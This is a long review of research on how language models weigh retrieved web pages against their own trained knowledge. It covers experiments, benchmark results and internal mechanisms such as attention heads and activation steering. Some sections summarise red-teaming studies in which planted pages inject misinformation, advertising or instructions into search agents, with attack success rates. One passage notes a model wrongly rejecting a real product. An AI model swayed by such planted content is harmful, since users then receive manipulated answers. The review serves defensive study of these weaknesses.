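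As a second measure of how firmly a model knows a fact, Jeripity Venkata counted how often editors had revised each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The theory was that often-revised facts appear in training data in more versions. After accounting for page views, the number of revisions did not predict whether the model followed the web page or its memory. Marjanović and colleagues had earlier found revisions to be the better predictor, but their questions included facts that change over time. For a fixed fact such as a director's name, revisions may reflect little more than the editors' enthusiasm.

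The third prediction has the clearest support, because changing only the instructions moved the results by between 29 and 94 points.

The first prediction is weaker. Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the text and relied on the contrast between the two early studies. ClashEval also contradicts the idea that a model's certainty matters little when it reads a single document. Its models had not stated an answer beforehand, but their confidence still made a difference. One possible explanation is that models followed the bare sentences so consistently that certainty had no detectable effect.

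The framework comes from one independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. The researcher also appears to have made a citation error, crediting one of the findings the framework tries to reconcile to a 2024 paper by Augenstein but listing the identifier of the paper by Xie, Zhang and colleagues.

### The same conflict in different tasks

Sun and colleagues tested how models handle the same conflict in different tasks. They chose questions with at least two defensible answers and asked each in several ways to find out which answer a model favoured. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model, a real passage that supported another answer, or a version of that passage rewritten to be implausible. For example, a plausible passage might attribute the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to the planet's gravity, while an implausible one might attribute them to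 a dance party.

Conflict between a passage and a model's memory made little difference when the model only had to copy the relevant sentence. But every model did worse with contradicting passages when it had to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six, scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. So a model's memory can also affect its answers on tasks where it should rely only on the text.

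The passage influenced answers even more on tasks where the model should rely on memory. When told to answer only from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2 percent of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8 percent when an implausible passage disagreed, and 33.7 percent when a plausible one did. The 38-point gap between implausible and plausible passages supports the ClashEval finding that absurd errors are easier to resist.

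That result seems inconsistent with GPT-5.5's 6 percent under a similar instruction. GPT-5.5 is a later model, and the texts also differed. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, often with real arguments for an answer that some people accept, while Jeripity Venkata used one unsupported sentence and an explicit warning that it might be wrong. An instruction to rely on memory may therefore work well against a bare assertion and poorly against a well-argued page. Testing both kinds of text on one model would check this. The questions behind the 33.7 percent have more than one defensible answer, so the figure measures how well GPT-5.2 held to its own view, not how often it was right.

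The task also affects research on the subject, because many studies use a language model to grade answers. A grader has to compare an answer with a reference and ignore its own opinion of both. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The answer being graded repeated a passage whose recommendations included motor oil, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less often than the human graders agreed with each other.

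### More than one page

When a model reads several pages, its answer depends partly on how many of them support each option. Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that models which readily followed a lone contrary passage tended to keep their own answer when a second passage supported it. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) reports the same preference for evidence that matches memory, and also that models lean towards the answer that appears more often. One page that agrees with the model may therefore be enough to stop it changing its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

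In ClashEval, adding four related documents to the altered one reduced the share of false answers GPT-4o adopted from 58 to 38 percent. For Claude Opus, that share fell only from 29 to 24 percent, and the share of true corrections it accepted fell from 90 to 78 percent, a larger drop than GPT-4o's.

Repetition can have some of the effect of extra evidence. Sun and colleagues compared a passage that explained why the model's view was wrong with one of the same length that only repeated itself. When the model had to answer from the passage, repetition worked about as well as explanation or better. When the task called for both sides of a conflict, the errors that remained after repetition favoured the answer that appeared more often.

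### Dates, sources and page design

In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, Chiang and Lee (2024) tested whether models respond to the cues people use to judge a website. They gave each model two pages with opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, then swapped one feature between the pages. Many of the questions were about invented things, such as a "PantheraX genome project", so the models had no prior knowledge of the answers.

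The publication date had a large effect on which page the model followed. When Chiang and Lee told GPT-4-turbo the current date, it answered "no" to 93 percent of the invented questions if the "no" page was dated 2024 and the "yes" page 2020. With the dates reversed, it answered "no" to 20 percent. Some models used the dates only when they were told the current date.

The source had almost no effect. Swapping Wikipedia with WordPress, a platform for personal blogs, or CNN with a site known for fake news rarely changed the answers in a consistent direction. When asked, the models could identify Wikipedia as more trustworthy, and most mentioned the sources in their explanations, but they didn't give the better source more weight.

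Page design affected only some of the models that saw the pages as screenshots. Claude 3 Haiku answered "no" 79 percent of the time when the "no" page had professional styling and the "yes" page was plain, and 10 percent of the time when the styles were reversed. GPT-4o showed no such preference. In its explanations, Haiku misread the plain page or attributed a sentence to the wrong page, and it never mentioned the design. The styling may therefore have affected how accurately it read the pages rather than how much it trusted them. The effect shrank when the model also received the pages as text, which is how most search tools supply them.

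### How strong the evidence is for each factor

The wording of a question can matter as much as anything on the page. Fouilhé and colleagues found that replacing a question-and-answer format with a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed how often one model gave the remembered capital by 95 percentage points, although their abstract puts the largest such effect at 80. Further training made the instruction-following version of Ministral-3 rely on memory more, but made Qwen3 rely on it less. Larger models generally kept their own answers more often, partly because the smallest had never learned many of the facts.

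The ratings in the table take into account the artificial text used in most of these experiments and the number and age of the models tested.

| Factor | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An instruction to use the text or memory can reverse the outcome | Strong that it matters, in tests on recent commercial models; its size against well-argued text is disputed |
| Plausibility | Models follow small or believable errors more than absurd ones | Fairly strong, from ClashEval and Sun and colleagues, though many of the false texts were artificial |
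| Prior confidence | Models keep well-known or confident answers more often | Moderate; Fouilhé and colleagues found the expected link with how common a country's name is in 17 of 31 models, but not in the largest |
| Number of agreeing passages | Models lean towards the more frequent answer and towards one they already held | Moderate; several studies agree, mostly on older models |
| Wording | Rephrasing a question can change the choice completely | Strong for models of up to 32 billion parameters, with very short artificial prompts; the direction is hard to predict |
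| Date | Models favour the newer of two pages | Moderate; one study of 2024 models, which compared pages with each other and not with memory |
| Appearance | Some models favour a styled page in a screenshot | Weak; only the Claude 3 models, mostly on invented topics |

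## What kinds of web content mislead models, and how strongly?

A web search returns whole pages, which can mislead in more ways than the short texts used in most experiments on conflicts between a text and a model's knowledge. Pages may disagree with each other, come from an unreliable site, contain a planted falsehood, or give accurate information about a slightly different question. Most tests of such pages use questions that models can't answer from their weights, so they measure the related skill of choosing among sources rather than distortion itself.

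### Pages that disagree with each other

A search can return contradictory pages even when nobody has tried to deceive anyone. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, built ConfRAG, a test set of 1,814 questions with an average of 9.6 web pages each. For 57.2 percent of the questions, some pages supported incompatible answers. One question was whether to avoid dairy when you have a cold. The answer was yes on one page, because a milk protein can increase mucus, and no on two others.

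Yuan and colleagues selected questions likely to divide opinion, so the percentage does not describe the web as a whole. It is compatible with Augenstein's report that conflicts are rare in text retrieved for real claims.

For each question, Yuan and colleagues gave seven models five of the pages, told them how many groups to find, and asked them to group the pages by answer. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the human-checked groups, the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.47 and human volunteers scored 0.69. Much of this gap comes from formatting errors. A response scored zero if it put a page in two groups or left one out, which GPT-4.1 did in 24 percent of cases and the volunteers never did. GPT-4.1's valid groupings averaged about 0.61. The test measures whether a model can recognise a disagreement between pages, but not whether the disagreement leads it to a wrong answer.

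In *SEALQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured wrong answers to questions for which an ordinary search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. They planted no web content, and revised the questions until several models repeatedly failed. People also found the questions hard: five researchers with unlimited use of Google answered an average of 38.8 percent correctly on a sample of 50.

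On SEAL-Hard, a set of 254 of these questions, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4 percent correctly without search and 11.0 percent when the researchers inserted Google results into its prompt. Its correct answers fell from 57 to 28, so it lost at least 29 of the original 57. The distortion rate would be at least 51 percent, although some of the lost answers may be refusals. Another table in the paper gives 19.3 and 15.4 percent for the same model, which would lower the minimum to about 20 percent.

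The losses were largest on questions whose answers never change, where search could help least. DeepSeek-R1 went from 26 right answers to 12 on the 79 questions of this type, and from 4 to 5 on the 64 questions whose answers change within a year.

Search results did harm even when they didn't mix correct and misleading answers. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 12 points on questions where the expected results contained no correct answer, and about 11 on questions where they contained both kinds. The number of unhelpful pages can also matter. In another test, Pham and colleagues put one page with the answer ahead of real but unhelpful pages. GPT-4o mini answered 24.0 percent of the questions correctly with 12 unhelpful pages and 3.9 percent with 30. GPT-4.1-mini fell only from 32.7 to 29.5 percent.

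Scores on the same questions were higher with newer models and better search tools. GPT-5 scored 37.8 percent without search and 63.8 percent with OpenAI's built-in search, but Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions and couldn't rule out that it had found the answers online. GPT-4.1, which gives a cleaner comparison of search methods, scored 15.0 percent without search, 14.6 percent with inserted Google results and 20.5 percent with the built-in tool.

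### Unreliable sources

Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in 2024, some of the summaries recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, trace both to jokes, apparently from Reddit posts and the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Their test measures whether models disregard sources that a careful reader would not use for facts.

GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. Some imitated Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times* or Wikipedia. Others imitated Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction or a rambling text with no author. Each had a matching web address, and the models had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources.

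The table gives failure rates in percent for the three least reliable sources: 4chan, fan fiction and the unattributed text. In the first task, the model should have declined to answer, because the only document with an answer was unreliable. In the second, a reliable document gave a different answer from the unreliable one. In the third, the model wrote a summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, and failed if it used information from the unreliable one.

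| Model | Only an unreliable source | Reliable source disagrees | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100 | 10–28 | 20–46 |
| o3 | 99–100 | 1–28 | 41–56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71 | 3–16 | 5–25 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always repeated an unreliable source when it had no other source, but usually rejected the same kind of source when a better one contradicted it. Eight of its nine scores in the second task were 8 percent or lower. An unreliable page is therefore most dangerous on subjects where the search finds no good page that contradicts it.

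The third task shows how unreliable information can get into an answer without contradicting anything. In one case, Gemini's reasoning correctly labeled a document as fan fiction and included a note to be cautious, but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in that document.

These results seem to conflict with Chiang and Lee's finding that swapping a page's source between Wikipedia and WordPress had almost no effect. But Chiang and Lee changed only the source label, while Ahdritz and Kleiman's documents also differed in style. Models may respond more to a 4chan post's style than to its stated source. The instructions also differed, since Ahdritz and Kleiman warned the models about unreliable sources.

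A second version of the test supports the explanation about style. Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters articles with real articles from unreliable news sites and inserted a conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o failed 28.8 percent of the time, compared with an average of 20.3 percent on the artificial documents, where the styles were easier to tell apart. Gemini failed 24.0 percent of the time, mostly because the test counts "I don't know" as a failure and Gemini gave that response to 22 percent of the questions. In one case, it identified Reuters as the more trustworthy source but still declined to answer.

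### One false article among thousands

The author of a planted falsehood wants readers to believe it, unlike the author of a joke or fan fiction. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured the effect of a single false article. They used GPT-5 to generate four small artificial webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 sites about invented people, laws and organisations. Models could search and read for up to 100 rounds before answering. In half the runs, the first search also returned a false article as the top result.

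One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent study, and presented the correct figure as a common mistake.

The false article reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, o3's from 48.4 to 16.7 percent and GPT-4o's from 27.2 to 3.8 percent. GPT-5 used about 6.5 searches and page reads per question with or without the false article, so the contradiction didn't lead it to investigate further. In some runs, it read several correct articles and still gave the false figure. Every model had been told that articles might contain fabrications and that it should check several sources. On 50 of the questions, people using the same search tool scored 98 percent without the false article and 93 percent with it.

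These results don't directly test the models' memory, because Shah and Ozgur removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without search in at least two of four attempts. The models therefore had almost no knowledge of their own to help them choose between pages. If the subjects had been real, a model might have noticed that the false figure was implausible.

Shah and Ozgur suggest that models give too much weight to the top result, but they tested only that position, and other experiments suggest otherwise. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* reports that a planted page's rank made little difference to its influence. Rank still matters on the real web because it determines whether the page reaches the model.

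### Planted pages among real search results

In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) added one unreliable page to the end of a list of five real Google results. Their 300 test cases cover five kinds of harm: misinformation, biased answers, advertising, harmful advice and prompt injection, in which a page contains instructions aimed at the model. Their main measure, the attack success rate, is the percentage of runs in which the page had its intended effect. It covers all five harms, so it isn't a rate of factual error.

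They tested each of 15 models in up to three set-ups. In the first, the model received the results of one search. In the second, it could run up to three searches of its own choice. The third was a "deep research" system, which splits a question into parts, searches in several rounds and reviews what it has found. The unreliable page appeared only in the first search, so later searches could turn up better evidence. The table shows the attack success rate in percent for four of the models.

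| Model | One search supplied | Model chooses searches | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 70.8 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9 | 4.9 | 16.1 |

The table includes the study's highest and lowest rates, 90.5 and 4.9 percent. Further searching helped most models, but GPT-5-mini did worse with deep research than when it chose its own searches. Misinformation was the most effective kind of attack on average. In the one-search set-up, it succeeded 35.6 percent of the time against GPT-5 and 97.2 percent against GPT-4.1.

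The selection of cases raises these rates. Dong and colleagues kept a case only if the unreliable page had misled Qwen3-8B and the harm had not occurred without the page. They kept 60 of 318 candidate misinformation cases. The results describe how other models handle pages known to have misled a small model.

GPT-5 resisted these pages much better than the false articles in the artificial webs. The difference in subject may explain this, since a model has some background knowledge of the real world but none of an invented one. The measures also differ. Shah and Ozgur counted every wrong answer, while Dong and colleagues counted only the outcome that the planted page was meant to produce.

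Dong and colleagues tried two defences. A reminder in the prompt to be careful with unreliable websites had little effect. A separate model that read the results first and removed suspicious pages roughly halved the attack success rate in the two systems they tested. The filter caught 44.2 percent of the unreliable pages, so the improvement is about what one would expect from removing them. The 44.2 percent figure doesn't show how many good pages the filter also removed. Most of the pages it caught were easy to recognise, because Dong and colleagues had not tried to disguise them.

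The filter was GPT-4.1-mini, the model that attacks in the study succeeded against most often. It could identify some unreliable pages when that was its only task, but it used similar pages when answering a question. Ahdritz and Kleiman also found that the models they tested could rank sources by reliability but often used the worst ones anyway.

### Several pages that seem to agree

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* describes SearchGEO, a test of whether planted pages can make a model recommend a particular product or service. The test uses 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaces one or three of the top search results with planted pages.

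The rate of successful manipulation averaged 13.4 percent across 13 models, ranging from 0.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. These rates aren't directly comparable with error rates because they measure recommendations, and a recommended product can be real and even adequate.

Success rates depended heavily on the kind of manipulation. Text hidden from human readers succeeded less than 3 percent of the time on average. A single page with forged credentials succeeded 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 24.8 percent for three pages that appeared to agree independently and 37.2 percent for three pages that cited one another. The pages that appeared to agree independently succeeded 73 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash.

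Success rose with the number of different sources, but not when the same source appeared repeatedly. This qualifies Sun and colleagues' finding that repeating a claim within a passage can work as well as explaining it. When models choose between web pages, sources that appear independent seem to sway them more than repetition alone.

Models that resist misleading content can also reject things that are real. In a smaller test about software add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected a real product, OpenClaw, in 8 of 10 cases with no planted pages. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite error, accepting fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several planted pages supported them. A low rate of successful manipulation therefore doesn't prove that a model can tell good evidence from bad.

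### True text about a different question

An accurate page can still mislead a model, as the one about Taylor Swift's Album of the Year wins did. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of error systematically in *Lazy Grounding*. In their example, presenters at an Academy Awards ceremony first announced the wrong winner for Best Picture. When asked for the official winner, a model found a correct statement of which film had been announced first and answered with that film.

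For each of 400 questions from four test sets, Zhang and colleagues wrote a similar question with a different answer. They then asked models the original question, but added accurate documents about the similar one to the material the models could search. For three of the test sets, they combined these documents with live Google results and ranked everything by similarity to the model's query. They never published the documents online.

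Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and test set. The largest loss was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch on the xbench test set, where its score fell from 69.3 to 52.0 percent. Averaged across test sets, Tongyi lost about 9 points and GPT-5 mini about 8.5, while Gemini 3 Flash lost only 0.3.

Gemini's average is low because its score on one test set rose from 43.0 to 52.3 percent. In one case, it used the answer to a neighbouring question as a clue to the correct answer. A filter that removed such documents would also have removed useful evidence.

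Gemini may also have lost less because it read fewer of the documents. On xbench, the added documents appeared in the search results for all 100 questions analysed. Tongyi opened at least one of them on 74 questions and Gemini on 2. Opening a page doesn't by itself cause an error, and a model that is already struggling may open more pages.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a model switched to the neighbouring answer on questions it had got right before. On xbench, Tongyi switched on 20.7 percent of these questions and GPT-5 mini on 19.0 percent. These figures resemble distortion rates, but the models had used ordinary search to get their original right answers, rather than relying on their weights alone.

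Accurate but misapplied text is harder to filter than false text because a fact-checker would approve every sentence, so the filter has to compare the page with the exact question. In a separate test, telling GPT-5 mini to make that comparison itself reduced its use of neighbouring answers from 20.7 to 14.3 percent, but raised its accuracy with the added documents by less than two points.

### Text written by AI

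Language models wrote most of the misleading text in these experiments. GPT-5 wrote Shah and Ozgur's articles, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the pages for SafeSearch, and GPT-5.4-mini drafted those for SearchGEO. SearchGEO also tested planted text rewritten by Claude and found similar differences between models, so the results don't depend on one model's writing style.

AI-written text can mislead models, but these experiments don't show whether it misleads them more than human writing does. Testing that would require putting the same false claim in both kinds of text, with similar length, style and detail.

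The planted claims were also deliberate, whereas false claims on real AI-written pages are more likely to be hallucinations, unintended model errors surrounded by accurate information. ClashEval found that models adopt small errors more readily than large ones, which suggests that models could easily adopt a slightly wrong figure from an otherwise good article. The faulty AI-written guidance that Thomas and colleagues describe in shipping forums could mislead models in this way if a search retrieved it. If several sites published text from the same model, they might also repeat its mistake and appear to agree independently. Both effects are plausible, but measuring them would require tracing false claims from real AI-written pages into the answers of models that retrieve them.

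### How the misleading page reached the model

Most of these error rates apply only when the model has already received the misleading page. The table shows how the page reached the model in each test and whether the test compared answers with and without search, which is needed to measure distortion.

| Source | How the misleading text reached the model | Compared with no search? |
|---|---|---|
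| Yuan and colleagues | Google returned it for questions chosen as controversial | No |
| Pham and colleagues | Google returned it for questions chosen to produce poor results | Yes |
| Ahdritz and Kleiman | The researchers put it directly in the input | No |
| Shah and Ozgur | The researchers put it at the top of the first search | No, except to remove questions GPT-5 could answer |
| Dong and colleagues, main test | The researchers added it to real results | No |
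| *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* | The researchers replaced real results with it | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | The researchers added it to the searchable material, and its similarity to the query decided its rank | No |

The risk to a user is the chance of retrieving a misleading page multiplied by the chance that the page changes the answer. The experiments with planted pages measure only the second. Dong and colleagues provide some evidence on the first. They collected 8,933 Google results for 1,000 plausible queries and had GPT-4.1 judge the sites. It classified 4.3 percent as probable content farms, which publish large numbers of shallow articles to attract search traffic. Content-farm pages are low in quality but not necessarily false, and the figure leaves out false pages on better-looking sites.

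Dong and colleagues also ran a small test without planting any misleading pages. Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without Google, and its answer changed on 46 of them. In most of those cases, the model became more accepting of a risky treatment, often after retrieving personal blogs. The questions favoured obscure and unsettled subjects, where poor pages are more common, and some of the changes may be due to chance. The 4.6 percent of answers that changed is far below the 85.5 percent attack success rate for the same model when the researchers supplied a misleading page with every search. The two tests used different questions and counted different outcomes, but much of the gap probably exists because ordinary searches seldom return a page that can change the answer.

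## Where inside the model is the disagreement settled?

A false page changes a model's answer when it influences the final prediction more than what the model learned in training. To find the parts responsible, researchers intervene in the model while it answers. They switch off a component, strengthen or weaken its output, or replace that output with one from another run, then check whether the page's answer or the one learned in training becomes more likely.

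These interventions are possible because each layer adds to a token's hidden state instead of replacing it. If *x* is the hidden state, *a* the combined output of a layer's attention heads and *m* the output of its feed-forward block (the layer's other main part, which processes each token separately and appears to store many facts), then after layer ℓ

*x*ℓ = *x*ℓ₋₁ + *a*ℓ + *m*ℓ.

Setting *a* or *m* to zero removes one contribution and lets the rest of the calculation continue. But every later layer then works from a different hidden state, which makes the results harder to interpret.

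### One false sentence, layer by layer

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced how two early language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, processed a false capital city given in the prompt. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of France is Rome, then asked for France's capital. They used only countries whose capitals the model could name without help.

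In GPT-2 XL, switching off feed-forward blocks changed the prediction mainly in the early layers, where these blocks seem to add associations to words such as "France". Switching off attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. To see when the answer arrived, Jin and colleagues converted each layer's attention output at that token into the word it most strongly supported. The eventual answer appeared mostly in the second half of the model's 48 layers.

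They then stopped the last token from attending to particular words. The results suggest that the last token first takes in the kind of answer needed (a capital), then the country, and only then a candidate answer. When the model was going to answer Paris, hiding "Rome" from the last token made Paris more likely, while hiding "France" in the same false sentence made Paris less likely, because the last token had been drawing the remembered capital from the hidden state at "France".

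When the prompt also contained a correct sentence, GPT-2 XL gave the right capital 97.6 percent of the time, but it copied the name from that sentence instead of recalling it from the country. If live search works the same way, a model given one accurate page and one inaccurate page may be choosing between two copied answers, even when it could recall the right one on its own.

### Memory heads and context heads

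Jin and colleagues scored each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads by how much it contributed to each answer. They called the heads that favoured the remembered answer *memory heads*, and those that favoured the answer in the text *context heads*. Both kinds were concentrated in the middle and late layers. In this account, the conflict arises where the two groups' outputs combine at the last token.

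To score each head more exactly, they used path patching. They ran the model on the original prompt and again with the false capital replaced by a meaningless placeholder, recording every head's output both times. Then they ran the original prompt once more, replacing one head's output with its output from the placeholder run and holding all other heads at their original outputs. The resulting change in the gap between the two answers measured that head's contribution.

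Switching off the heads that worked against memory raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7 to 93.7 percent, averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Switching off the heads that worked against the text raised the share of answers taken from it from 50.3 to 88.8 percent. Heads chosen using facts about capitals also affected other facts, though less strongly. In GPT-2 XL, the share of remembered answers rose from 42.2 to 74.4 percent for official languages and from 41.5 to 53.1 percent for continents.

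Telling GPT-2 XL to answer from memory reduced its remembered answers about capitals from 59.2 to 12.5 percent. The commercial models that Jeripity Venkata tested usually followed such an instruction when the false text was a single sentence, so removing heads may be less necessary for them. Jin and colleagues also tried their method on real retrieved passages, but only to make models follow the passages more closely. They did not measure what else the models lost when the heads were removed.

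### Heads that change role

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether an attention head keeps its role when the false text changes. They gave the small model Gemma-2b each question with no false text, with a single false sentence, and with a fluent false paragraph, such as one about LeBron James's career in tennis.

Li and colleagues took the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer in the single-sentence version. In the paragraph version, removing two of those heads lowered it instead. For one of the two, removal raised the probability by 0.13 with the sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although heads whose removal helps the text's answer would be memory heads in Jin and colleagues' terms, and the reversal does not depend on which label is used.

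Whole layers were no more consistent. Only six of Gemma's 26 layers had attention components whose removal favoured the remembered answer in all three versions, and only one had a feed-forward block whose removal did the same.

Interventions that helped separately could also interfere with each other. When the model was given false paragraphs, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. It rose to 0.12 when Li and colleagues switched off the most useful head and to 0.24 when they switched off the top three, but fell to 0.14 when they switched off the top ten.

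A simplified two-layer model shows how this can happen. A single head in its second layer does two jobs: it copies a word from the text and recalls a fact about the subject. The model gives the remembered answer when

exp(*C*₂)·*C*₄ > exp(*C*₁)·*C*₃.

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ set how strongly the head attends to the copied word and to the subject, and *C*₃ and *C*₄ set how strongly it turns each into an answer. The head relies on the first layer's head to locate the word to copy. Without that, it can only recall, so switching off both heads removes the remembered answer that the intervention was meant to protect. Li and colleagues show that, under strong simplifying assumptions, ordinary training can produce a head like this.

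Their remedy, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), first uses four example facts to select only heads whose scaling helps in all three versions of a question. It then runs the model once without changes, saves those heads' outputs, and adds scaled copies of them during a second run. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over six kinds of fact. PH3 is Jin and colleagues' method of switching heads off.

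| Model | Method | No false text | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | None | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| | PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 78.7 | 11.0 | 0.4 |
| | PH3 | 80.7 | 78.1 | 39.2 |
| | JuICE | 84.5 | 84.2 | 84.7 |
| Phi-2 | None | 62.4 | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| | PH3 | 62.5 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| | JuICE | 62.5 | 53.4 | 50.2 |

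The models gave almost no right answers after reading a fluent false paragraph, but JuICE recovered most of them, so the facts were still available inside the models. Both selecting the heads and running the model twice matter. A version that selected the same heads but ran the model only once reached 52.7 percent on Gemma's false paragraphs, compared with 73.4 percent for the full method.

In these tests, however, any added text that contradicted the model was false. JuICE pushes the model towards its memory whether or not that memory is right, so somebody has to decide beforehand which source the model should follow.

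### Neurons that affect copying slightly

A feed-forward block consists of thousands of units called neurons. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied *entropy neurons*, which mostly change how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next words but barely change their ranking. They looked for them in the last layer, partly by measuring how much of each neuron's output points in directions that barely affect word scores. In Phi-1.5, a model with about a billion parameters, they selected 12, fewer than 0.2 percent of the layer's neurons.

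Holding those 12 neurons at their average activity made the model copy more from the prompt. When the prompt falsely stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, Phi-1.5 changed its answer from English to Japanese. Overall, holding these neurons fixed changed the source of the model's answers more than doing the same to about 99 percent of randomly chosen groups of 12.

But only 0.4 percent of remembered answers changed to the answer in the text, compared with 0.2 percent for random groups. Most of the effect was on answers that had matched neither the text nor the model's memory. Of these, 2.5 percent changed to the text's answer, compared with 0.3 percent for random groups. The effect was less distinct from chance in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. Entropy neurons may restrain copying a little, but they can't explain much of the choice between page and memory.

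### One direction for the whole choice

Activation steering changes a hidden state directly, without identifying the heads that produced it. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, ran questions with and without a contradicting passage and averaged the hidden states at the last token of each prompt. The difference between the averages gives a direction *v*. During a new question they replace the hidden state *h* with

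*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where a positive α pushes the model towards memory and a negative one towards the text. They make this change at a single layer, the one where the two averages point in the most different directions.

The middle columns of the table show how often four models gave the remembered answer on NQ-Swap, a set of passages with names swapped in the way Longpre and colleagues devised. The last two columns show scores on CRAG, a test with real web snippets, where Lou and colleagues steered the models towards the text. All figures are percentages.

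| Model | NQ-Swap, unsteered | NQ-Swap, steered to memory | CRAG, unsteered | CRAG, steered to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 | 56.8 | 23.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 54.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 27.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2 | 59.0 | 27.3 | 28.5 |

JuICE came within four points of these NQ-Swap results on every model. A direction calculated from NQ-Swap also worked on some other datasets. In Llama, it raised the share of remembered answers from 15.8 to 83.9 percent on fluent false paragraphs, but only from 35.7 to 38.9 percent on CounterFact, a set of altered facts. Some answers didn't change. One model still placed Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa under strong steering.

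Lou and colleagues claim that the direction also helps with retrieved documents, but their largest gain, from 62 to 82 percent for Llama, comes from a test that counts the false answer as correct. The test, RGB, has 100 questions with deliberately false passages, so a higher score means more distortion. In one case, steering changed the model's answer for the winner of the 2020 US presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and this counted as an improvement. On the CRAG snippets, which are closer to live search, the gains were between one and three points.

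Steering towards memory also introduces errors. Llama had correctly answered every question that came with no contradicting text, but steering made between 2 and 19 percent of those answers wrong, depending on the collection. The highest of these rates exceeds every distortion rate in Kale's live-search experiment. The two experiments used different questions, but a filter that steered every answer could do more harm than the pages it was meant to guard against.

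Steering also reduced the number of usable answers. On MacNoise, a set of questions with altered retrieved passages, Llama's remembered answers rose from 46.7 to 72.4 percent, while its valid outputs fell from 1,047 to 749. If the percentages refer to valid outputs, as the layout of the results suggests, the number of remembered answers rose from about 489 to 542 on MacNoise and fell from about 780 to 753 on CounterFact.

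Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, found that making a model copy from the text was much easier than getting it to answer from memory again. They steered three models with one or two billion parameters, using a direction based on the difference between sentences that asserted a false answer and sentences that only mentioned the same word. Making a model copy took a steering strength of 3 and worked at several places in the prompt. Restoring answers from memory took a strength of 30, worked only at the tokens of the false answer, and made the models' writing less fluent. With this stronger steering, correct answers on one test rose from nearly zero to 66 and 74 percent in the two larger models, but only to 25 percent in the smallest.

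Part of this asymmetry may come from the instructions, which told the models to copy an answer from the text if it contained one. Lou and colleagues steered larger models from the end of the question and still recovered many remembered answers. The two results may therefore be compatible, but neither gives much reason to expect restoring memory to be easy.

### From short prompts to pages of search results

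Most of these experiments tested models of 13 billion parameters or fewer on a sentence or paragraph. Lou and colleagues report the same general trend in four larger open models. Steering requires access to a model's hidden states, so the company running a closed commercial model could apply it but customers can't.

A more basic difficulty is that attention heads chosen on short prompts could have the wrong effect on a web page, which is much longer. Li and colleagues reversed the role of some heads just by expanding one false sentence into a paragraph, and a page differs from a paragraph more than a paragraph differs from a sentence. A page may repeat a false claim in several wordings, surround it with accurate statements and contain other names that could answer the question. *Where Knowledge Collides* reports that even when the contradiction is within the model's own weights, fewer heads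 clearly determine which answer the model gives for real-world facts than for controlled examples.

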